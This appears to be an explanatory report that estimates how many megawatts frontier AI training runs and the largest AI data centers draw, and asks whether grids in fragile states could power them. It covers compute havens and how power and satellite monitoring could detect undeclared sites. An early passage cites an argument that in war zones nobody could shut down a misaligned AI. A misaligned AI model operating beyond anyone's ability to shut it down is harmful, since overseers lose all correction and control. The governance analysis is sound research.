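# Electricity demand of frontier AI training compared with grid capacity in fragile states

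## What is being compared when a training run is set against a national grid?

Companies train the strongest AI models in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that draw as much electricity as a town or, at the biggest sites, a city. Could a fragile state power that kind of training? Fragile states are countries or regions whose authorities cannot reliably control land, services or security. A developer there would also need other things, including chips, which are hard to get, but the territory itself would have to supply the electricity.

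People make this comparison because many rules for AI rely on large computing sites being hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explained that training at scale takes thousands of chips, heavy cooling and a great deal of power, all of which outsiders can notice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six would use satellites to find undeclared sites and five would monitor power consumption. Monitoring helps only where somebody can act on what it finds. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expected AI work to move to lax jurisdictions, as finance and shipping have, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, warned of a "compute haven" similar to a tax haven. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict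 and AI Risk*, add an argument they call speculative, that in war zones nobody may have the jurisdiction, access or security to shut down a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

The comparison with shipping is imperfect because a data center needs electricity where it is located, while a ship can fly Liberia's flag without drawing on Liberia's grid. In Nussbaum's own example of an offshore AI business, the holding company is in Bermuda and the profits go to Guernsey, but the data center is in Brazil.

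### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a stretch of time. A kettle that draws 2,000 watts and boils in three minutes uses 100 watt-hours. A 10-watt bulb uses the same amount in ten hours, so the two cost the same to run. But the kettle draws 200 times as much power while it is on, and the wiring has to be able to carry it.

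Larger units of power go up in thousands: 1,000 watts make a kilowatt, 1,000 kilowatts a megawatt (MW), and 1,000 MW a gigawatt (GW) (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *Measuring electricity*). One megawatt drawn for an hour is a megawatt-hour (MWh). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the average American household's use at about 29,000 watt-hours a day. That is an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so 1 MW covers the average use of roughly 830 American homes, and a 100 MW data center draws as much as about 83,000 of them. Homes in poor countries use far less, so the same data center would equal many more homes there.

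A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. A country that generates 3.5 million MWh in a year averages about 400 MW over the year's 8,760 hours, but that average doesn't show whether supply meets demand at seven in the evening. A training run needs high, steady power day and night, so it depends much more on supply in the worst hours than on the yearly total.

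### Four figures for one grid

A country's installed capacity is the sum of its power plants' nameplate ratings, or the output they would produce if they all ran at full power at once. *Capacity vs. Energy*, a primer from the grid operator ISO New England, defines a nameplate rating as the manufacturer's figure for the most a generator can produce without exceeding its design limits. Installed capacity therefore includes the full rating of a gas plant that has no gas.

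Actual output is what the plants deliver. Engineers call the ratio of actual to possible output over a period the capacity factor, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration publishes it for American generators by month and type. Some gap between the two is normal everywhere, because rivers run low and machines need repair. In a fragile state the gap widens, and one cause can worsen another, as the World Bank's *In the Dark* (2023) described in Myanmar after the military takeover of 2021. Two large plants that ran on imported liquefied gas stopped, and domestic gas ran short. To compensate, operators ran the hydropower dams harder from the middle of 2021, and by January 2022 the water left for generation had dropped sharply. Then four hydropower units had to shut down for maintenance.

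Peak demand is the highest load that users place on the grid, or would place if supply allowed. When a grid runs short, the operator sheds load, deliberately cutting off some users to keep the rest of the system running. The meters then record only what the operator managed to serve, so the recorded "peak" measures supply. Unmet demand, the difference between what users want and what they get, is always an estimate and usually a low one, because the grid's records omit factories that switch to their own diesel generators during an outage and households that were never connected. The World Bank counts over four million such households in Myanmar.

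An invented grid shows how far apart these figures can lie. It has 1,000 MW installed, and this is an evening late in the dry season:

| Plants | Installed (MW) | Delivered (MW) | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 500 | 220 | Low reservoirs |
| Gas | 350 | 130 | Fuel for only some of the turbines |
| Diesel | 150 | 50 | Two of three engines awaiting parts |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | |

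Homes and businesses with a connection want 600 MW that evening, 200 MW more than the grid can supply, and the operator is already rotating blackouts among its customers. Subtracting this peak demand from installed capacity would misleadingly show 400 MW free, enough for a very large data center.

The grid has spare capacity at other hours and in other seasons. At three in the morning demand might fall to 350 MW, leaving 50 MW idle until people wake up, but a training computer has to run all day. In the rainy months the dams might deliver 480 MW instead of 220, raising total supply to 660 MW and leaving 60 MW spare even in the evening. A run of a few months could perhaps fit into that season, but it would leave no reserve for a breakdown.

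A grid with no spare power can still supply a data center if the people who control it are willing to black out more homes. On the invented grid in the dry season, a 100 MW data center with first claim on supply would leave 300 MW for other users, who want 600 MW. Whether the grid could power the data center therefore depends on whether power taken from other users counts. There is no power left over, but some fraction of the 400 MW supply could be diverted, and the size of that fraction depends on politics as well as engineering.

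### The computing side

A training run is one continuous process that produces a model. For weeks or months, chips work through an enormous body of data and adjust the model as they go. The chips form a cluster, a group with links fast enough for all of them to work on the same model at once. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can resume if it stops.

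The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier runs, which train the most capable models, at around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, the work would take about 400 million years.

FLOP measure an amount of work, much as megawatt-hours measure an amount of energy. Converting FLOP into megawatts requires assumptions about how long the run may take and how fast the chips will actually run. Chips never sustain their advertised peak speed for a whole run, and the share of it they achieve is called the run's utilization. A small cluster can do the work of a large one if given more time, so a weak grid slows a run down before it rules the run out.

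Existing and proposed rules set very different thresholds for what counts as a "strong" model. California's law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. They set the limits low partly because nobody knows what scale becomes dangerous, and partly because better algorithms keep increasing what a given number of FLOP can achieve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they place near the frontier of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A grid that could not power a run at California's threshold in a sensible time might still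 power one that the draft agreement would ban.

A single run also accounts for only part of the electricity a developer uses. Ostrovsky cites estimates for three AI companies in which final training runs made up less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. The rest included experiments and discarded models. Comparing one run with a grid therefore makes the grid look more adequate than it would be, unless the developer already knows what to train and gets it right the first time.

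IT power is what the computing hardware needs. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is what the grid has to supply. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers from satellite images and permits distinguishes average PUE over a period from peak PUE, which is the ratio of the most power the site can draw to the most its computers can draw. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies' sites and 1.4 elsewhere. Peak PUE is the relevant measure here because a grid has to meet peak demand.

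IT power is well above the chips' rated power because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. For one common Nvidia system, Epoch AI's factors for this extra equipment multiply to 1.74. At that ratio, 1,000 watts of AI chips need 1,740 watts of IT power and, at a PUE of 1.4, about 2,400 watts from the grid, so counting only the chips understates demand by more than a factor of two.

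In a marginal case, the PUE alone can determine whether a grid can supply a cluster. Take a cluster with 50 MW of IT power on the invented grid in its rainy season. At a PUE of 1.2 it needs 60 MW, which is exactly the surplus. At 1.4 it needs 70 MW, and some neighborhood loses power. The PUE rises on hot days because cooling uses more electricity, and in much of mainland Southeast Asia the hottest weeks come late in the dry season, when reservoirs are low.

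### The places and their statistics

Electricity supply in the places worth comparing fails or holds up for different reasons. Myanmar, a sizable country in a civil war, has many power plants but too little fuel, and its network is under attack. Laos is poor and has weak institutions, but its government controls the territory, and the country sells large amounts of hydropower to its neighbors. A training run there would be limited less by how much power exists than by how much others have already bought. Laos also shows that a place can have electricity to sell without being beyond any authority's reach. People worried about havens tend to conflate these two conditions. Breakaway regions, which govern themselves but are recognized by few or no governments, are mostly small, and their supply can depend on a patron or on the state they left. In some states at war, enemies have struck power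 stations and transformers, so a prewar capacity figure may include equipment that has since been destroyed.

Data for all of these are poor, partly because sources use the same name for different measurements. For the invented grid, a ministry could report 1,000 MW, an engineer at the utility 400 MW, and a newspaper in the rainy season 660 MW, and all three would be right. Figures also differ in whether they include exports, imports, private generators or districts outside the government's control, and news reports often omit which of these are included.

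Some figures are doubtful because authorities in a war have reasons to exaggerate a recovery or the damage their enemies do, while their opponents have reasons to understate both. Outside bodies can check only some of these claims. The World Bank reports 229 attacks on Myanmar's grid between February 2021 and April 2023, but attributes the count to the authorities. The Bank also found that available capacity had fallen by more than 2.5 GW since 2021. That finding is easier to believe because the Bank names the causes, but it dates from September 2023, and war can change a grid's capacity within a week.

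Estimates of computing demand also have errors, though smaller ones. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Mistaking installed capacity for delivered power on the invented grid gives an error of a factor of 2.5. For a fragile state, a measured output with a date and season is therefore more useful than any list of power plants. If a training run appears to fit by a factor of less than about two, nobody knows whether it does.

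## How much power do the largest AI data centers draw?

The two largest AI data centers in operation each have more than 1 GW of IT power, and cooling them takes additional power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, ranked a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 MW. Amazon owns the chips there, and the AI developer Anthropic uses them. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was second at about 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, was third at about 824 MW. A newer Epoch AI list ranks Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

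The table shows the newer list's top five sites and two Chinese ones. It gives computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI chip first shipped in 2022) needed to match a site's peak speed.

| Site | Country | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
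| Stargate Abilene | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | United States | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | United States | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Facility power is higher than IT power, at about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle (assuming a PUE of 1.2) and about 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 (assuming 1.4). Colossus 2 therefore needs 40 percent more facility power than New Carlisle, though only 20 percent more IT power. With those ratios, Colossus 2 would have needed more facility power than New Carlisle even on the November 6 figures. But the ratios are Epoch AI's defaults, and nobody has published a measurement for either site.

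These figures are also capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because chips sit idle or need maintenance. New Carlisle would average about 750 to 1,000 MW, though its suppliers still have to be ready to deliver the full 1,240 MW.

Not all of this power comes from a grid. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi to get the site running quickly. The first Colossus, in Memphis, also ran partly on gas generators while it waited for a bigger grid connection. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports that the first Colossus drew 150 MW, equal to 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand. That implies a peak of about 3,000 MW for the Memphis utility.

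### Sites outside the United States

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is closer in size to what a small country might consider building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 170 MW of IT power, or about 240 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. The campus had 42 MW in June 2025 and should reach 351 MW in early 2028. Epoch AI counts only about 76 percent of the buildings' capacity because that is the reported share of server racks in the area that are occupied.

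Horinger also gets much less computing out of each megawatt than Colossus 2. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) explain that U.S. export controls have left Huawei's chips slower and less efficient than Nvidia's. Based on the table, a site with Horinger's hardware would need about 250 MW to match the computing that Colossus 2 gets from 100 MW. A developer who could get only the less efficient chips would therefore need a grid that could supply much more power for the same work.

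China has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the Bayin Ulanqab campus, whose chips may belong to ByteDance, at 221 MW now and 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. An earlier version of Epoch AI's ranking listed DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, at 473 MW, which is more than Bayin Ulanqab's current figure.

Press reports mention gigawatt-scale sites in China, but a building's planned power is a poor guide to how much its chips draw. Tom's Hardware, reporting on a 1 GW data center of the developer Z.ai, pointed out that China can put up the building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. DeepSeek is planning another such site in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode (2026), the company wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips there for inference (running finished models to answer users) and does not currently plan to train models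 on them.

### How outsiders estimate the power

Companies seldom publish a site's power, so Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Computers turn their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts identify the type of cooler, count the units and their fans, measure the fans, and apply a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, the formula gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI then divides by an overhead factor to get IT power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat.

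If the number of chips is known, a simpler and more reliable method is to multiply it by the power each chip's server draws, then by 1.14 for the rest of the IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses both methods. A SpaceX filing for investors described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this to mean server power, which gives 239 MW of IT power. Two further expansions brought the server power to at least 830 MW by June 2026, which gives the 946 MW in the November ranking. Estimates based on the visible cooling equipment and the power equipment were about 850 MW and 900 MW. The three estimates differ by at most 11 percent, which makes this one of the better-supported figures.

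Air permits also help in estimating a data center's power draw. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need a permit that lists the number and size of their generators. The generators' combined capacity is a fair guide to a site's peak power draw because they often cover all of it, though at the largest sites they increasingly cover only part.

The figure for New Carlisle is less certain because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air and without visible cooling equipment, so the main method doesn't work there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) infers the latest increase, from 910 to 1,037 MW, from a rule of thumb about how many months pass between finishing a roof and switching on the chips. Epoch AI had forecast that increase for June 2026, but moved it to October after satellite images from June still showed unfinished generators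 and cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's usual margin of a factor of 1.4 gives New Carlisle a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. Colossus 2 and Abilene both fall within that range, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The cooling formula appears more accurate, with results between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values, but Epoch AI tuned it on those same values. The formula can also be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the type of cooler. They once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small to draw that much power, because they had treated its air-cooled condensers as cooling towers.

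Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Data centers below 100 MW are the hardest to find, and a weak grid would be more likely to host one of those than one the size of Colossus.

### One site, many jobs

A training run at one site can draw no more than the site's capacity, and it usually draws much less. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, share Colossus 2. Even a company with a site to itself would split the power between training, experiments and inference. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI power was divided about equally among those three uses.

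New Carlisle has only one user, and its planned campus could reportedly support a single enormous training run. EPRI notes that Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary. A run ends after some months, but the site keeps drawing power because chips worth billions of dollars are too expensive to leave idle.

Known training runs draw far less power than the biggest sites can supply. The runs that drew the most, among those EPRI could identify in August 2025, were for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. They used at least 100,000 H100 chips in the first Colossus, which then had a peak capacity of around 150 MW. OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed 22 MW and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, around 3 MW. *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's data and current to August 2026, still puts the largest known run at just over 100 MW, less than a tenth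 of the IT power at Colossus 2. Developers disclose little about their recent models, so there may have been a larger run whose size outsiders don't know.

A training run can use more power than one site can supply if it is split across several. Google trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, and has reportedly built clusters whose parts are 15 to 50 miles apart. Splitting a run this way reduces the load on each local power line or substation, but it helps much less in a small country where all the sites would draw on the same national supply.

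### How fast the numbers are growing

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. These rates imply that computing per megawatt has grown roughly 40 percent a year, which matches the improvement EPRI reports for leading AI chips. In January 2019, the top AI supercomputer, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had a power capacity of 13 MW, according to Epoch AI.

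Builders can add almost a gigawatt in about 16 months. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had reached 946 MW.

The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. At a PUE of 1.2, that would be 2.7 GW of facility power. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW in 2028, Stargate New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion 1,632 MW, while Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW in 2027. All of these fall short of the trend, which doubles every ten months and would rise from 1,246 MW to about 4.3 GW in the eighteen months to the middle of 2028. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction starts, so a larger one may yet appear, and much of it could be finished by then if it were built as fast as Colossus 2.

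The power drawn by the largest training runs has grown at a similar rate, 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025 in EPRI's analysis. The estimated rate depends on the method. EPRI fitted a trend to the five largest models at each date, whereas Poleg follows only the single highest-power run and finds a twentyfold rise since GPT-3 in 2020, or about 1.6-fold a year over six years.

### The forecast for 2030

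In August 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, starting from about 100 MW in early 2025. They got there with a simple relation between yearly growth factors:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (run-length growth × efficiency growth)

A training run needs more power when it uses more computation, and less when it spreads the same work over more days or uses more efficient chips. Compute is growing fourfold a year, while runs are getting 26 percent longer and chips 40 percent more efficient, so power should grow by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27, a year. This is close to the growth EPRI observed.

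The forecasters assumed that compute would grow 4.2-fold a year through 2030, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, continuing the trend since 2018. They put efficiency growth at 33 to 52 percent a year. The lower figure averages two historical estimates. The higher one adds a doubling of efficiency over five years from a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let chips work faster. Epoch AI now believes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, so developers have already made much of that one-time gain.

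The third input was growth in run length, at 10 to 20 percent a year. This is slower than in the past, which is the main reason the forecast rises faster than the historical trend. Many frontier runs already took about 100 days, and the longest disclosed run among recent large models took 180. Extending a run beyond 14 or 15 months is counterproductive, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. Sampling from the ranges for all three inputs gave power growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with a central estimate of 2.6.

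Compute growth is the most important input and the least certain. If compute grew threefold a year and the other inputs stayed at the middle of their ranges, the largest run in 2030 would need about 1.7 GW. If compute only doubled each year, it would need about 250 MW. EPRI expected fourfold annual growth to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s. At that rate, clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and the gains from scale might no longer justify the expense.

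The forecast's inputs also affect each other. Developers who cannot make their training runs longer might buy more chips, as the forecast assumes, or they might settle for less computation, which would slow the growth in power use. More efficient chips could lead them to do more computation instead of using less power. The forecasters did not model whether anyone could supply the electricity, and they doubted that 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

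The largest known training runs have so far drawn less power than forecast. Even at the forecast's slowest growth rate, the largest run should have passed 300 MW by August 2026, but Poleg's chart showed it just above 100 MW at that point. Secrecy may explain some or all of the gap. Colossus 2 alone could have powered three 300 MW runs at once, so a shortage of large sites does not explain it.

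## How many megawatts does one training run need?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of recent frontier runs, needs roughly 59 MW from the grid if it takes 90 days on Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than a twentieth of the facility power of Colossus 2, and about 15 percent of the 400 MW that the invented grid delivers on a dry-season evening. The figure depends on several assumptions. Using a newer Nvidia chip would cut it to about 36 MW, and spreading the run over 180 days on H100s would cut it to about 30 MW.

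### The formula

The number of chips is the total work divided by the work that one chip does during the run:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × run time)

The power follows from the number of chips:

facility power = chips × power per chip × PUE

Here "power per chip" includes the chip's share of the server, memory and networking equipment.

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, it averages about 396 trillion. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.08 × 10^21 operations in that time, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips need 45.5 MW of IT power, and a PUE of 1.3 raises that to 59 MW. Over its 2,160 hours, the run uses about 128 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

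The 1.4 kilowatts is twice the chip's rating of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the rating by 2.03 to cover the rest of the hardware, which gives 1.42 kilowatts. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI data, lists 8,192 H100s at 12 MW and another 8,000 at 11 MW. Those figures match 1.42 kilowatts per chip after rounding, so they may come from the same calculation and are weak confirmation of it.

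### Newer chips and smaller numbers

Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 system, which came after the H100, has a peak speed of about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 processors of this generation and 239 MW of IT power, or 2.17 kilowatts per processor. With the other assumptions unchanged, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 12,900 of these processors and 36 MW of facility power.

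Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the GB200's peak speed, which would cut the power to 18 MW if utilization stayed at 40 percent. Utilization usually falls, though, because memory and the links between chips don't speed up with the arithmetic. A figure in megawatts is therefore hard to interpret without the number format. The format matters even more on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which work 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, according to Vladimir Nesov. He estimates the size of AI models on the forum LessWrong and gave this figure in a comment there on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

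A developer under export controls might have to use worse chips. With the hardware at Huawei's Horinger campus, which provides about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, the same run would need 88 MW at a PUE of 1.3. That assumes Huawei's chips also reach 40 percent utilization.

The table applies the formula to runs of different sizes, all with 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.3.

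| Total FLOP | H100 chips, 90 days | Power on H100s, 90 days (MW) | Power on H100s, 180 days (MW) | Power on GB200s, 90 days (MW) | Energy on H100s (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 59 | 30 | 36 | 128 |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 590 | 300 | 360 | 1,280 |
| 10^28 | 3,250,000 | 5,900 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 12,800 |

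The smallest run in the table would hardly register on a national grid. The largest is beyond any site now operating, even with GB200s.

### Taking longer

Doubling the run time halves the number of chips needed and so halves the power, while the total energy stays the same. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s needs 59 MW for 90 days, 30 MW for 180 days, or 15 MW for a year.

Companies rarely stretch a run to a full year. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argued that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. The forecast for 2030 uses a looser limit of 14 or 15 months. A government that only wanted a model of a certain ability, and didn't mind being behind, could ignore both limits, but it would still have to keep the run going through every power cut that year.

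### Low utilization

Forty percent utilization is a reasonable target for an experienced team with good equipment. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent when they estimated the cost of Chinese companies' runs. Those companies used the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. At 20 percent utilization, the 59 MW run would need 118 MW.

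The later stages of training use chips even less efficiently. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, most developers apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model has to write long answers piece by piece, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assumed 5 to 20 percent utilization for this stage.

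Suppose half of the 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization. A cluster that would otherwise finish in 90 days would need 225. To finish in 90 days, it would have to be two and a half times as large, with a capacity of about 148 MW. Actual consumption would probably be lower, because chips waiting for data draw somewhat less than their full power. Total FLOP, the measure most rules use, does not reflect this difference in capacity.

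### Checking the formula against real runs

Few developers publish enough to test the formula, but some makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, report how many chip-hours they used. The total FLOP can then come from a standard approximation:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. Training takes about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for a given token, and these are called the "active" parameters.

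DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula predicts 2.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million for pretraining, or about 54 days on 2,048 H800 chips. That implies a utilization of 35 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and utilization was only 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, so the run lost most of the theoretical gain from the smaller format. For a 54-day run of that size, the formula gives 3.2 MW, close to EPRI's estimate of around 3 MW.

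The formula is less accurate for Llama 4 Maverick, a newer open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. The model has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens. Meta reported 2.38 million H100-hours, about 50% more than the formula predicts.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's statements about Grok 3 and about how much it had scaled up since. *Power & grid demand* gives the run's size as 10^26.7 FLOP, or about 5 × 10^26.

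| Run | Total FLOP | Chip-hours from the formula | Chip-hours reported or estimated | Implied utilization (of 16-bit peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | 2.7 million | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 352 million | 246 million | 57% |

A utilization of 57 percent would be very high for 16-bit training. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates may be off. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

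Grok 4 also shows that the formula overestimates energy use. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 310 GWh of electricity, whereas scaling up the 128 GWh example gives about 640 GWh. Part of the difference comes from the chip-hours, and a little from Epoch AI's lower PUE of 1.2. The rest comes from the formula's assumption that every chip draws full power all the time, whereas Epoch AI assumes that average draw during training is about three quarters of peak draw. At three quarters of peak draw, the example run would use about 96 GWh. It would still require 59 MW, since the grid has to meet the peak.

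The formula also seems to overstate peak power slightly. It gives 182 MW for 100,000 H100s, but the first Colossus had a peak capacity of about 150 MW when it held at least that many. Across all these cases, the formula is within a factor of about 1.5 for chip-hours, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 6 MW run from a 60 MW one.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave the best evidence so far of how much computation a leading model takes. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and many with considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on social media and, as backslashN noted, clarified that the total includes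 reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

By the formula, training most of a frontier company's 2026 models would take no more than 59 MW per run for 90 days on H100s, or 36 MW on GB200s. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would need 18 MW on H100s or 11 MW on GB200s. Heavy use of reinforcement learning could double or triple these figures, but they would still be far below the capacity of the sites where Anthropic's chips are.

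Besides secrecy, better algorithms may explain why the largest known runs have fallen behind the forecast for 2030, which assumed steady growth in training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in models came from better algorithms and that compute was a poorer guide to progress than outsiders expected. He added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. Other companies' models of similar ability may therefore have needed more compute.

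Anthropic gave no figures for individual models. The word "most" allows exceptions, and the most likely ones are the largest and most capable models, which matter most here. The statement also covers only released models. Charts Anthropic published the same day include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Each of the three could have taken far more than 10^26 FLOP to train without contradicting the statement.

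Nesov's outside estimate, in a comment on backslashN's post, is that the Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP, while Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may have taken more. Nesov used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0, which would need about 109 MW on GB200s or 178 MW on H100s over 90 days. For a still larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, Nesov guessed 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would need about 545 MW on GB200s over the same period.

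These are guesses, and such guesses can be far off. Nesov had supposed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit numbers, using the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, but cut that to about 25,000 H100s after the disclosure. The revised cluster needs about 46 MW by the formula.

### Why the same ability takes less power each year

The power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls over time because chips do more computation per watt and developers find training methods that need less computation.

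Leading AI chips have become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. Epoch AI found an annual gain of 26 percent for a broader set of chips used in machine learning. The improvement from the H100 to the GB200 was closer to the lower rate. For 16-bit calculations, it cut the power needed for the example run from 59 MW to 36 MW, a 1.6-fold efficiency gain over a little more than two years.

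Algorithms have improved much faster, though the rate is harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single score for each model's capability. They then related the score to training compute:

capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

In this equation, k is how much capability rises with extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each family with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of that size cuts the compute needed to reach the same capability by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 5.9, which they round to six.

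On those trends, a year of progress would do the following to the 59 MW run:

- Better chips reduce it to 59 ÷ 1.4, or about 42 MW.
- Better algorithms then reduce it to 42 ÷ 6, or about 7 MW.

A developer stuck with the old H100s would get only the algorithmic gain and would need about 10 MW.

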